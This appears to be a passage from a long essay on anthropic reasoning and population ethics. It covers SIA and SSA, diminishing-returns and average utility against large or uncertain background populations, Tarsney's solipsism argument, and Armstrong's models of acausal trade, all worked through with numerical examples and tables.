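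Carlsmith declines to rest his case for SIA on bets, partly because how someone should bet depends on too many other things, including whether she uses evidential or causal decision theory, cares about her copies, adds or averages their welfare, has bounded utility, and sticks to plans she would have made earlier. If we combine all of these into one policy, we may lose track of which one is responsible for a result.

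He also thinks some of our questions are simply about what is true. Someone who wonders whether the universe contains vast numbers of people like her may want to know whether it does, rather than which possibility has the highest stakes. She may also need some picture of the world before she can decide how to bet. Believing that a dog exists, he says, is different from loving it. If acting on our beliefs would lead to a policy that we would have wanted to rule out in advance, we can follow the better policy without changing the beliefs. In the case of double counting, he would likewise correct how Beauty bets and leave her belief in SIA alone.

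Carlsmith also objects that a policy chosen from the outside, as in Armstrong's approach, still depends on somebody's probabilities. We stipulated the 1% in the workshop case, but a real agent has to get it from somewhere. If her evidence about the universe already depends on her own existence, there may be no purely non-anthropic starting point. Yet Carlsmith recognises that reasoning from such a starting point can be a relief, and he accepts that some people will deny any real difference between expecting something and betting on it. The workshop owner can use the as-if probability to make a choice with known stakes, but not to work out how many other workshops to expect.

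### Games with a random number of players

Economists face a similar question when they study auctions, elections and other games in which players don't know how many others are taking part. Milchtaich, in *Random-Player Games*, gives an example in which there is either one player or a million identical players, with equal probability. An outsider gives each possibility a probability of one half, but for a player, the odds that she is not alone are a million to one. In general,

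P(n − 1 others) = n × P(N = n) / E[N],

where the left-hand side is a player's probability and P(N = n) is an outsider's. This has the same form as SIA, but it can come from ordinary conditioning. Suppose a lottery picks the workshop owners from a pool of 1,000 people, taking a hundred in the populous world and one in the small world. A particular person has a 10% chance of being picked in the populous world and a 0.1% chance in the small one. If she is picked, the weights are 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 and 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099, which again gives about 50%.

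Nobody disputes this when the pool is real, because the people who lose the lottery still exist. SIA and SSA differ on whether coming into existence is like winning such a lottery. A pool is also hard to construct if N has no upper limit. Milchtaich shows that if the potential players are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, no way of choosing among them gives them all the same beliefs about the number of others.

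For one distribution, a player and an outsider have the same expectations in a surprising sense. Myerson (1998), in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*, studies games in which the number of players follows a Poisson distribution. If the mean is m, the probability of n players is e^(−m) m^n / n!. A player's probability of n − 1 others is therefore

n × P(N = n) / m = e^(−m) m^(n−1) / (n − 1)!,

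which is also the outsider's probability of n − 1 players in total. Myerson calls this property environmental equivalence. If an outsider expects a thousand voters, each voter expects a thousand others. According to *A survey of queueing systems with strategic timing of arrivals* (2020), the Poisson distribution is the only one with this property. The reason is that the property requires n × P(N = n) = m × P(N = n − 1) for every n, which fixes each probability in terms of the one before.

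For any distribution with a finite variance, the player's rule implies that

expected number of others = E[N] − 1 + Var(N) / E[N].

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so an agent should expect E[N] others. The formula gives different results for the earlier examples with E[N] = 1. If exactly one agent is certain to exist, it expects no others. An agent who exists because of a coin toss between two agents and none expects one other, and an agent in the all-or-nothing gamble on a hundred expects 99. These prospects are equally good on a total objective, but the agents in them should expect very different numbers of potential partners.

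SSA gives the same answers in these three examples, but not when a hundred rooms fill independently, each with a probability of 1%. Under SIA, the occupant of room 1 expects 0.99 others, 1% for each of the other 99 rooms. Under SSA, with only the occupants in the reference class, she expects about 0.58, because SSA favours worlds with fewer occupants, where a given occupant is more likely to be her. She would have to believe that the chance of someone being in room 2 is only 0.58%, even though she knows it had a 1% chance of filling and nothing in room 1 could affect it.

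## Does it matter how many others are already at work?

An agent's output adds to what others produce. If B others exist whatever we do, one more agent adds u(B + 1) − u(B), and Ω more add u(B + Ω) − u(B). On a total objective, B makes no difference because every agent adds the same amount. With diminishing returns, B can completely change the answer because each agent adds less when more already exist.

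### A background of known size

Suppose a million workshops already exist and value is the square root of their number. One more adds √1,000,001 − 1,000, or about 0.0005. A hundred more add about 0.05, so a 1% chance of a hundred more is also worth about 0.0005. That chance is worth 0.99998 times as much as one certain extra workshop, compared with only 0.1 times as much when no other workshops exist.

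The square-root curve still bends, but the last of the next hundred workshops adds only 0.005% less than the first. When B is large, the ratio is about (Ω − 1)/(4B) below 1, so the background must be large compared with Ω for the ratio to be close to 1. The table gives the ratio for a 1% chance of a hundred more agents.

| Others who already exist (B) | √N | log(1 + N) | N/(N + 1) | 1 − exp(−N) |
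|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99998 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | 0.016 |

The last column is an exception, because the number of agents already at work makes no difference. Under 1 − exp(−N), each further agent adds 37% as much as the one before, however many there already are, so a hundred more agents are always worth about 1.6 times as much as one more. The stretched version, 1 − exp(−N/1000), stays at 0.95 for the same reason. A ceiling isn't enough to keep the ratio constant, since N/(N + 1) also has one and its ratio changes with the starting number.

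A background also gives the gamble a clear value under average utility, since there is always something to average. Suppose B workshops make staples of quality 4, and any we add make staples of quality 6. Adding one raises the average by 2/(B + 1), and adding a hundred raises it by 200/(B + 100). The ratio of the second gain to a hundred times the first is (B + 1)/(B + 100), which is about 0.9999 when B is a million.

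### Which theories become additive

Tarsney and Thomas prove that many theories in population ethics behave like this. They consider adding one of two groups, X or Y, to a background population. One theory converges with another if, whenever X is better than Y on the second theory, adding X to any large enough background is better than adding Y on the first. How large the background must be can depend on X and Y. They also prove that, as the background grows, the two theories come to agree on how much better one option is than another, which matters for choices under risk.

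The average view shows how this works. Suppose the background contains Z people with average welfare c. Adding n people with total welfare T raises the average by

(T − cn) / (n + Z).

The numerator is the value of the new group under critical-level utilitarianism, with c as the critical level. If Z is much larger than either group, the denominator is almost the same for both, so the numerator determines which group ranks higher.

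Even a modest background population can reverse a choice. In the earlier example, we could either raise ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 or create n people with welfare 1.5, and an average utilitarian preferred the first however large n was. Now add 3.5 billion others whose welfare is 0. Raising the ten billion gives an average of 20/13.5, or about 1.48. If we create n people instead, the average approaches 1.5 as n grows, so this option is better once n exceeds about 540 billion.

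| Theory | What it converges with | What the background must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Critical-level utilitarianism | Large, with average welfare equal to the critical level |
| Variable-value views | Critical-level utilitarianism | The same |
| Total or average welfare minus a penalty for inequality | A sum of some function of each person's welfare, usually a form of prioritarianism | Large, with a fixed distribution of welfare |
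| Rank-discounting with weights that level off above zero | Total utilitarianism | Large, and including enough people worse off than those we add |

For the third row, the penalty must vary smoothly with the distribution of welfare. One of the penalties that Tarsney and Thomas consider is proportional to the average gap between two people's welfare, multiplied by population size. If everyone in the background has welfare 0 and the penalty is a quarter of that product, their formula implies that someone with welfare w contributes w − |w|/2. A life at 10 then adds 5, but a life at −10 subtracts 15, so suffering counts for three times as much as happiness. The egalitarian therefore chooses like a prioritarian, even though she started out caring about how people compare.

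Rank-discounting gives less weight to people who are better off than others. In its geometric form, the weight of each person's welfare is a fixed fraction of the weight of the person ranked just below. This form does not converge with any additive theory that counts every gain in welfare as an improvement. As with 1 − exp(−N), this is because the weights keep falling by the same proportion however many people there are. Under this theory, if enough people in the background have welfare 100, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. Tarsney and Thomas think such results make the geometric theory especially implausible.

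Convergence also weakens one reason for accepting diminishing returns, which was to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose 10²⁰ creatures exist with welfare 0. On the average view, adding 10¹⁵ people with welfare 0.01 is better than adding ten billion with welfare 100, because the first group has ten times the total welfare. Tarsney and Thomas call this Repugnant Addition. If the background population is well off instead, the critical level is positive, and adding many people with lives just worth living can be worse than adding a few in misery. Average and variable-value views have both implications, depending on the background, while the kind of additive theory Tarsney and Thomas consider has only one.

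### How large is the real background?

Tarsney and Thomas begin with animals on Earth, since we can't change how many lived before us. They assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. Multiplying these figures gives at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰, compared with about 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived.

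The background is large even if we give animals less weight. If a mouse counts as a fiftieth of a person, the mammals still count as about 10¹⁶ people. Weighting them by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces this to about 10¹³, a thousand times the number of people now alive.

Life elsewhere could add far more. The universe appears to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of all life should be out of our reach. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this part of the estimate, because nobody knows whether life exists elsewhere.

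These numbers are large enough to make a square-root objective nearly linear for some choices but not for others. Suppose there are 6.6 × 10¹⁷ lives in the background. A tiny chance of adding 10¹⁷ more, roughly the number of people who would live if Earth kept its current population for another billion years, is worth 96% of what it would be worth if each added life counted as much as the first. But Bostrom has estimated that a civilisation spread through space could support 10⁵² lives, and a tiny chance of adding those would be worth only about 10⁻¹⁷ of what it would be worth if each counted equally.

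Tarsney and Thomas work through a case of this kind for the average view. Ten billion people with welfare 1 are alive now, and 10¹⁷ people with welfare 2 will follow unless there is a catastrophe, which has a probability of one half. The background has average welfare 0. They calculate that each person alive now should give up about 0.00000002 units of welfare to reduce the risk by one in a hundred million if there is no background, 0.00004 if the background contains 10¹³ individuals, and 0.2 if it contains 10²⁰. The answer matches critical-level utilitarianism only in the last case. With 10¹³, the answer depends on the size of the background, and an even larger future population would hardly change it.

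The right background also depends on the objective. Someone who places diminishing value on additional happy creatures can be confident that there have already been very many. Someone who values inhabited planets may have no background beyond Earth, and someone who wants snow leopards to exist needs information about that species in particular.

### Ignoring what we can't affect

An average utilitarian might average only over individuals in the part of the world that her choice could influence, leaving out the past and the distant universe. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the appealing idea that we have reason to make the whole world better. It can also put people who hold the same theory at odds with each other.

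In their example, Anne (the names are added here) first creates either one person with welfare 0, who will be dead when Ben chooses, or one with welfare −1, who will live at the same time as the people Ben creates. Ben then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6. If Anne chooses the person at 0, Ben leaves that person out of his average and creates the one at 6, so the average for Anne is 3. If she chooses the person at −1, Ben creates the three people at 5 because they offset the −1 more, and the average is 3.5. Anne therefore chooses the person at −1, although both she and Ben would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome.

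In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) discuss a related choice, whether an upper limit on value applies to the whole universe. They argue that if it does, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance, so value is approximately linear in the resources we control. This is their reply to the hope that a limit makes it easier to achieve a future close to the best possible, because a civilisation around a single star could already get close to the limit.

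A limit on the value of the difference humanity makes would avoid this, since the number of others would no longer matter. But Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance. In the earlier choice between one workshop for certain and a 1% chance of 101, the gamble was better by stochastic dominance once we counted the workshops elsewhere. Someone who takes the square root of the difference she makes still values the gamble at only 0.01 × √101, or about 0.1, and the certain workshop at 1, so she chooses the worse option.

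### When the background is uncertain

So far we have assumed that B is known. Suppose instead that a woman gives a 1% chance to being alone and a 99% chance to a million others existing. On the square-root objective, her workshop adds 1 if she is alone and about 0.0005 if she isn't. Multiplied by their probabilities, these amounts become 0.01 and about 0.000495, so the possibility that she is alone has about twenty times the weight of the alternative. On a total objective, the two possibilities have weights of 1% and 99%.

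The number of others already at work can determine what she should do. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a million others exist and a 1% chance that she is alone. One machine makes one unit only if she is alone, and another makes ten units only if the others exist. With a total objective, she should choose the second machine, which is almost a thousand times better in expectation. With the square-root objective, she should choose the first, even though it has a 99% chance of producing nothing.

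Uncertainty about the background also removes most of the equality that a known background restored. The next table again compares a 1% chance of a hundred more workshops with the certainty of one more, under square-root utility.

| Chance that no others exist (otherwise a million do) | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99998 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.998 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.85 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.40 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 |
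| 1 | 0.10 |

At a 1% chance of being alone, the ratio is already close to its value for someone who is certainly alone. Tarsney and Thomas say that their result carries over to expected value if a large enough background is certain to exist, and the table shows why that condition matters. Even a small chance of being alone is also a difficulty for the Forethought essay's argument, which relies on other civilisations being very likely. Under the bounded objective N/(N + 1), a 1% chance of being alone has about five billion times the weight of a 99% chance of a million others. If we count civilisations, we can't rule out being alone. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52%, and on a square-root objective for the galaxy, that possibility would have at least 72% of the weight. If we count creatures with welfare, the animals in Earth's past provide a background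 that few would doubt, though perhaps not a large enough one for what is at stake.

None of this is a reason to believe that one is alone. Pruss (2025) describes what happens if we treat it as such a reason. Suppose we want to maximise the average accuracy of everyone's beliefs, and each person considers only the effect of her own. Her accuracy affects the average more when there are few people, so she should lean towards believing that there are few. In the earlier workshop case, with a 1% chance of a hundred owners and otherwise one, a squared penalty for error would lead her to give the hundred-owner world a probability of only 0.01%, compared with 1% under SSA and about 50% under SIA. Pruss calls the result weird and notes that it matches none of the standard rules.

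### A one-in-a-billion chance that nobody else exists

The extreme case of a small background is solipsism, the hypothesis that only I exist and that other people are figments of my imagination. Tarsney examines its effect in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*. (Caspar Oesterheld had pointed out the problem for average utilitarians in a short blog post in 2017.)

Tarsney's average utilitarian, Ava, gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion. She believes that if solipsism is false, the world contains 10¹⁸ creatures with welfare. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others.

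| | Others exist (almost certain) | Only Ava exists (10⁻⁹) | Expected gain in average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million units for others | 10⁻¹² | 0 | about 10⁻¹² |
| One unit for Ava | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | about 10⁻⁹ |

The selfish option has a thousand times the expected value, even though the other option almost certainly does a million times more good. Ava should be selfish here as long as she gives solipsism a probability above about 10⁻¹². In general, she should give her own welfare a billion times as much weight as anyone else's.

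Tarsney argues that giving solipsism a probability below one in a billion would be overconfident. He thinks we should leave at least a 10% chance that the world is fundamentally different from how it appears. Most of that can go to possibilities nobody has thought of, but at least a tenth of it should go to known hypotheses. Solipsism is one of these, and he doesn't think that many others are far more plausible, or that thousands are equally plausible. He admits that this is guesswork, and the case for selfishness depends on it, because an average utilitarian who gives solipsism a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ should help the others.

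Variable-value views have a milder form of the problem. Tarsney multiplies average welfare by

f(n) = 1 − 1/(1 + 10⁻⁹n),

which is about 10⁻⁹ for one individual and approaches 1 for very large populations. A world with only one individual therefore counts for about a billionth as much as it does on the average view, and someone with Ava's choice should now help others. But his next character, Valerie, believes that there are 10²² creatures if solipsism is false, and chooses between one unit for herself and one unit for each of a thousand others. Helping them is worth about 10⁻¹⁹ and helping herself about 10⁻¹⁸, so she too should be selfish.

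The result depends on where the curve bends. If f stays almost straight until well beyond 10²² individuals, variable-value views behave like the total view here, and Valerie should help the others. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, offer a reason to think the curve must be nearly straight. They ask us to suppose that humanity's future is vast and that most people in it are much better off than a happy professor today. Most people would deny that the world would be better if that professor had never existed and everyone else were unaffected.

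We can work out what this answer requires. When a population of n with average welfare a gains one person with welfare w, the value a × f(n) doesn't fall if, approximately,

n × f′(n) / f(n) ≥ 1 − w/a,

where f′(n) is the slope of the curve. The left-hand side is the percentage by which f rises when the population grows by 1%, and on the total view it is always 1. If the average person in the future is ten times as well off as the professor, it must be at least 0.9. Since f is concave, half the population must then count for between 50% and 55% as much as the whole. For someone who accepts the judgement about the professor, f is thus close to a straight line all the way up to the size of that vast population.

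Spears and Stefánsson use this to argue that variable-value views lead to many conclusions as repugnant as those of the total view. The same near-linearity would keep Valerie from being selfish and bring the equivalence ratio close to 1. One could avoid it by accepting that the professor makes a splendid world slightly worse, which is hard to believe, but the Repugnant Conclusion is hard to believe too.

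The problem arises even without solipsism. Tarsney also considers an average utilitarian who thinks there is a 1% chance that the universe will only ever contain 10²⁰ creatures with welfare, and a 99% chance that it will contain 10⁵⁰. One unit of welfare raises the average 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller universe. After allowing for the probabilities, the smaller universe still has 10²⁸ times the weight. Ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't help, because 1% isn't tiny. The average utilitarian would also give little weight to the possibility that insects can suffer, because it would mean there are many more creatures to average over.

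Tarsney adds, however, that if 10⁵⁰ creatures are still to come, people alive now may be able to affect very many of them. An action that improved all 10⁵⁰ lives by one unit would raise the average by about one unit, so the large universe would no longer be negligible. The problem is therefore most serious for actions whose benefits don't grow with the population.

### Does the self-indication assumption cancel the effect?

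One reply is that Ava hasn't used her own existence as evidence. If she does so by SIA, this favours large worlds by exactly as much as averaging favours small ones. Suppose a world has prior probability p and contains N creatures, all of whom count as observers like Ava. SIA gives it a weight of p × N, and one unit of welfare raises its average by 1/N. Multiplying the two gives

p × N × (1/N) = p.

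Each world therefore counts according to its prior probability, as it does for someone with a total objective who doesn't use SIA. In Ava's case, the probability of solipsism falls from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻²⁷. The selfish option is then worth about 10⁻¹⁸ and the altruistic one 10⁻¹², so she should help the others. The universes with 10²⁰ and 10⁵⁰ creatures again count for 1% and 99%.

The same formula appears in a rule for average utilitarians that Tarsney credits to Teruji Thomas, which divides expected total welfare by expected population. This is the same as averaging over worlds with SIA's weights. Tarsney objects that the rule can favour an option that turns out worse whatever happens. Suppose the first option gives one person at welfare 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nine people at 20 if it lands tails. The second gives nine people at 11 on heads and one person at 21 on tails. The second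 has the higher average either way, but under the rule the first scores 190/10 = 19 and the second 120/10 = 12. Someone using SIA can avoid this by basing the weights on how many people she could already be, so that her choice doesn't change them.

The cancellation is exact only if the number of creatures Ava could be, given what she knows, equals the number included in the average. The average includes every creature with welfare, and most of Ava's 10¹⁸ are wild animals. She can't be one of them, because they don't wonder whether they are the only minds in existence. If she could be only M of the N creatures, the weight of the ordinary world is multiplied by M/N instead of 1. In her original choice, helping others is better only if M is above about a thousand. Counting all 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived is easily enough. But if M counts only people with exactly her memories and experiences,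 it may be 1, and then SIA changes nothing.

The reply also requires extreme confidence. Tarsney's figure of one in a billion came from modesty about metaphysics. Under SIA, Ava must divide it by 10¹⁸ merely because she exists, which is the Presumptuous Philosopher's reasoning applied to the existence of other minds. If she insists that one in a billion is her probability after taking her existence into account, she must have started with odds of a billion to one in favour of solipsism.

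Whether that is acceptable depends on the wider case for SIA, which is disputed. Bostrom and Ćirković argue in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that the physicist Ken Olum failed to defend SIA against the standard objections. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* defends SIA by arguing that every alternative entails accepting the Doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

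For many other objectives, SIA replaces the effect with a different one instead of cancelling it. Under the square root, one more agent adds about 1/(2√N), so multiplying by N leaves a factor of √N/2 in favour of large worlds. In the earlier example, a woman has a 1% chance of being alone and a 99% chance of a million others. The possibility that she is alone has twenty times the weight of the other without SIA, but with SIA the other possibility has about 50,000 times as much weight. Under N/(N + 1), one more agent adds roughly 1/N², so a factor of 1/N remains and small worlds still have more weight than their probabilities. Among the objectives in the first table, only the logarithm comes close to cancelling the factor of N.

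SIA also makes Ava more confident that the universe contains infinitely many creatures, if she gives that any chance at all. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that an infinite background might be the simplest case for their theory, because we could use the additive theory directly to compare the finite groups we can affect. But they note that an infinite population may have no well-defined average welfare, in which case Ava wouldn't know which critical level to use.

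## How does uncertainty about numbers change what agents offer each other?

An agent engaged in acausal trade has another reason to care how many others exist. A partner who doesn't exist can give nothing back, so the more an agent doubts that its partners exist, the less it expects to receive and the less it is willing to give.

### Two agents who may not both exist

Armstrong's simplest model has two agents in separate rooms. Each can raise the other's utility by giving up some of its own. Once an agent has given the other x units of utility, its marginal cost (the utility it loses per unit of giving slightly more) is x. An agent that gives x in total therefore loses x²/2, the area under the marginal cost line from 0 to x.

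The agents are in the same position, know this, reason in the same way and split the gains equally. Each can therefore expect the other to give the same amount as it does. If both certainly exist and each gives x, each has a net gain of x − x²/2, which is largest at x = 1. Each then receives 1 and loses 0.5 by giving, for a net gain of 0.5.

Now suppose that each agent knows it exists but gives the other only a probability q of existing. Its expected gain is

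qx − x²/2,

which is largest at x = q. Each gives q and pays q²/2. It receives q with probability q, or q² on average, so its expected net gain is q² − q²/2 = q²/2.

A partner that is 10% likely to exist is therefore worth 0.005, a hundredth as much as a certain one. Armstrong calls this the double decrease, because the partner is less likely to exist and also gives less if it does. The agents are still right to cut back, because if each kept giving 1, it would give up 0.5 for an expected return of 0.1.

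The gain falls with the square of q because the marginal cost rises linearly. If the marginal cost is instead x¹⁰, it stays near zero for small gifts and rises steeply beyond about 1. A partner who is 10% likely to exist is then worth about 8% as much as a certain one, so the second decrease almost disappears. If the marginal cost is 0.2 + x, it is at least 0.2 even for the smallest gift, so trade stops when q is 0.2 or less.

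### More than two agents

Armstrong first considers three agents who certainly exist, and supposes that helping one partner doesn't reduce what an agent must give up to help the other. Each agent gives up 0.5 per partner to provide each with 1, and receives 2 in total, for a net gain of 1. With n partners, the net gain is n/2. Halving the number of partners therefore halves the gain, so there is no double decrease when the agents know how many partners they have.

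It returns if there are synergies, meaning that an agent can serve several goals together with less effort than one at a time. If one agent wants staples and another wants green objects, for example, a third can please both by making green staples. Blue staples would similarly please the first agent and one who wants blue objects, but blue and green conflict. At the extreme, a single product suits everyone, so giving x to all n partners reduces the giver's utility by only x²/2. Each agent then gains nx − x²/2, which is largest at x = n, where it equals n²/2. With ten partners certain to exist, each agent gains 50, compared with 5 if each partner needs a separate gift.

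The equality for total utilities may not carry over to trade, which also depends on whether partners can share a gift. Suppose an agent has a hundred possible partners, each with a 1% chance of existing, and values what it receives linearly. If each partner needs a separate gift, the agent gives each 0.01 and gains 100 × 0.01²/2 = 0.005 in total. One certain partner is worth a hundred times as much, even though the expected number of partners is one in both cases. This is because the agent has to provide gifts for all hundred candidates, and on average 99 of them don't exist.

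In general, n such candidates are worth nq²/2, so it takes 1/q² of them to match one certain partner. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of existing, an agent needs a trillion candidates, of whom a million exist on average. Armstrong ends his series by suggesting that the number of potential agents could be so absurdly high that a lot of trade happens despite the obstacles. With separate gifts, the number has to be high enough to offset the factor of q².

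These probabilities are the agent's own, after it has taken its existence into account. Suppose each of a hundred rooms has a 1% chance of an occupant. If the rooms fill independently, an occupant gives each of the other 99 rooms a 1% chance of being occupied and gains about 0.005 from trade. If a common cause fills all the rooms or none, an occupant knows that it has 99 partners and gains 49.5. An outsider expects one agent in both cases. Judged from outside, the correlation makes the gamble poor for a square-root objective, but it greatly increases the gains from trade for agents who find themselves inside.

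### One certain partner or a small chance of a hundred

We now add diminishing returns to the case where one gift suits everyone. Every agent gives x, at a cost of x²/2, and receives x from each of its M partners. We assume that all agents have the same costs, beliefs about M and way of valuing what they receive, so they all choose the same x.

If utility is linear in the amount received, each agent's expected gain is E[M]x − x²/2, where M is the number of partners and x is the amount each agent gives. E[M] is 1 whether an agent has one certain partner or a 1% chance of a hundred, so in both cases agents give 1 and have an expected gain of 0.5.

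If receipts count by their square root, one certain partner gives an expected gain of

√x − x²/2,

which is largest at x ≈ 0.63, where it is about 0.60. A 1% chance of a hundred partners gives

0.01 × √(100x) − x²/2 = 0.1√x − x²/2,

which is largest at x ≈ 0.14, where it is only about 0.028.

| Partners | Gift and gain, linear receipts | Gift and gain, square-root receipts |
|---|---|---|
| One for certain | 1 and 0.5 | 0.63 and 0.60 |
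| 100 candidates, each independently 1% likely | 1 and 0.5 | 0.53 and 0.42 |
| 1% chance of 100, otherwise none | 1 and 0.5 | 0.14 and 0.028 |

If gifts stayed a fixed size, the all-or-nothing prospect would provide a tenth as much value as one certain partner, which is the equivalence ratio from earlier. Once agents adjust their gifts, trade is worth less than a twentieth as much as it is with one certain partner. Adjusting still limits their losses, because agents who kept giving 0.63 would give up about 0.20 in value to receive gifts worth 0.08.

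The square-root column assumes that the agent has none of the desired thing before it trades. If a million units already exist, a certain partner and a 1% chance of a hundred partners are again worth almost the same. But each further unit then adds so little that agents barely trade, giving only about 0.0005 and gaining roughly a ten-millionth.

### Which goals are easy to trade with?

This helps explain why Armstrong places diminishing-returns utilities between total and average utilities. An agent with a total utility values a partner's help the same however much already exists, while an agent with a diminishing-returns utility values it less the more there already is.

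Average utilities are the hardest to trade over because most partners have little to offer. If a million staples have an average quality of 5, a partner who makes one of quality 6 raises the average by only about a millionth. A partner who can only make staples of quality 4 helps most by making none. Armstrong thinks it is best for a single agent to maximise such a utility.

An average also has what he calls a negative side, meaning that someone in a separate room can lower it. This leaves its owner open to extortion, because others can threaten to make bad staples. A total or square-root utility that counts only good things has no negative side, since the worst a distant agent can do is make nothing, but its owner can still end up with a bad bargain.

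Armstrong also expects popular goals to attract more trade, since more agents are willing to give something in return. With diminishing returns, however, agents who share a popular goal are already producing a lot of what they want, so each has less need of a partner's help.

Suppose N agents share a goal and each makes one unit. A partner from elsewhere adds one more unit, and each of the N agents is willing to give back as much utility as it gains. The table shows their combined offer.

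| Value of the world's total | Combined offer when N = 100 | Combined offer when N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 10,000 |
| Square root | 5 | 50 |
| log(1 + total) | about 1 | about 1 |
| total/(total + 1) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Under the square-root objective, the increase in partners outweighs the fall in what each will offer, so popular goals still attract more trade than rare ones, though the advantage is much smaller than under a total objective. Under the logarithmic objective, the two effects cancel. Under the bounded objective in the last row, popular goals attract less trade than rare ones.

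### When only your own type expects you to exist

Agents who can't communicate can only estimate statistically what others are like, from facts such as how often life evolves and what it tends to want. Armstrong points out that unusual agents therefore have trouble trading, because they can't tell anyone that they exist. Simple goals have an advantage, since agents who start from different assumptions are still likely to think of them.

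An unusual agent's own existence may be evidence to it that its type is common, but other agents don't have that evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hundred agents of some type exist. Otherwise, there are almost certainly none, with a one-in-a-million chance that there is one. An agent who turns out to be of this type can be more than 99.9% confident that there are a hundred, on either the self-indication or the self-sampling assumption. Agents of other types still think the chance is only 1%, and they base their offers on that.

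Armstrong infers that such an agent will trade mainly with its own type, because only agents of that type expect it to exist. If they also share a single goal, they have nothing to exchange, because they already work for the same thing. An agent therefore has to consider what its potential partners infer from their own existence, as well as what it infers from its own.

An unusual agent can also have no reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagines a large group of people who share a goal and appoint one member to decide for everyone. By coincidence, she reasons about decisions in a way unconnected to how the others reason. Distant agents can't know this and will treat humanity the same whatever she does, so she can accept their help and give nothing back. The group can't plan to exploit this, because the appointment would then no longer be a coincidence. If every agent were unusual enough and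 had a different enough goal, there might be no acausal trade at all.

### Deals struck before anyone exists

These problems all arise because agents know that they exist and doubt that others do. To show what happens without that knowledge, *Acausal Trade* describes a hypothetical negotiation before the universe begins. Each utility function has a disembodied representative, and none of the representatives knows which agents will exist.

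Armstrong prefers a joint utility that gives less weight to agents who are less likely to exist. If the representatives instead agreed that every agent who comes to exist will maximise the plain sum of all the utilities, an agent with almost no chance of existing would count as much as one who was certain to exist, and would abruptly stop counting when its chance reached zero.

In the two-agent model with equal chances of existing, each agent gives 1 under this deal, however small q is. The representatives care about their goals whether or not their own agents exist, so each expects a gain of q × 1 − q × 0.5 = q/2. Halving q halves the gain, so there is no double decrease.

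If q is 0.1, an agent who already exists loses by honouring the deal, because it gives up 0.5 for an expected return of 0.1. This is why Armstrong thinks insurance against never existing always comes too late.

He contrasts this with a well-known puzzle, the counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it pays you a large sum if you would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Someone who thinks about such cases beforehand does well to commit to paying. But nobody can prepare for the possibility of never existing, because there is no earlier moment at which to commit.

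This need not conflict with anthropic decision theory, in which Armstrong has workshop owners follow a plan that nobody was there to make. Those owners all want the same thing, so the plan serves a goal each of them already has. Under a pre-existence deal, an agent would give up part of its goal for the sake of other goals.

Armstrong allows that an agent might have reason to agree to a deal if it can't tell whether it is real or a simulation run to negotiate it. If unrealised possibilities are real places and the agent cares about them, the deal becomes ordinary acausal trade. Otherwise, he thinks an agent should consider only agents that actually exist, and weight each by the probability that it exists given that the agent itself does. Two agents who can't both exist then give each other no weight. Some agents may also refuse any deal that doesn't leave them better off than no trade, and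 Armstrong expects this to make the double decrease worse.

Diminishing returns make pre-existence deals more attractive to the representatives. Suppose an agent with the square-root objective has an even chance of existing, with 10,000 units devoted to its goal if it exists and none otherwise. Giving up 100 units if it exists lowers its value from 100 to about 99.5, while receiving one unit if it doesn't exist raises its value from 0 to 1. The agent would therefore gain by trading 100 units for one. A partner with a total utility would also accept, since it is as likely to receive the 100 units as to give up the one.

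But an agent who wants insurance also needs a reliable partner. Under the square-root objective, a partner who is 1% likely to exist must offer 10,000 units to match one unit from a partner who is certain to exist. Under a total objective, 100 units would be enough. A risk-averse agent therefore prefers partners who are more likely to exist, even when others offer a better average return. It also gains little from partners who fail in the same circumstances as it does. It might still deal with improbable partners first to increase its expected resources, then trade those resources for a safer guarantee.

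### Where the returns diminish in Treutlein's model

In Treutlein's model of cooperation in large worlds, the number of civilisations is known, but what they want and what they can do are not. Each civilisation has a type, which covers both. An agent of type t expects a utility of

(what it contributes to its own goal) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × (what an agent of type t′ contributes to that goal),

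where n is the number of agents, p(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t gives to another agent being of type t′, and the sum runs over all types. When n is large, the first term hardly matters.

The formula adds up contributions from different places, so it suits a total objective. Treutlein acknowledges that this excludes average utilities and utilities with diminishing returns across all places combined, but he accepts the restriction because it makes the problem much easier. If n were uncertain, we could replace it with its expected value, provided that the mix of types didn't depend on n. Armstrong's equality therefore holds in this model by assumption.

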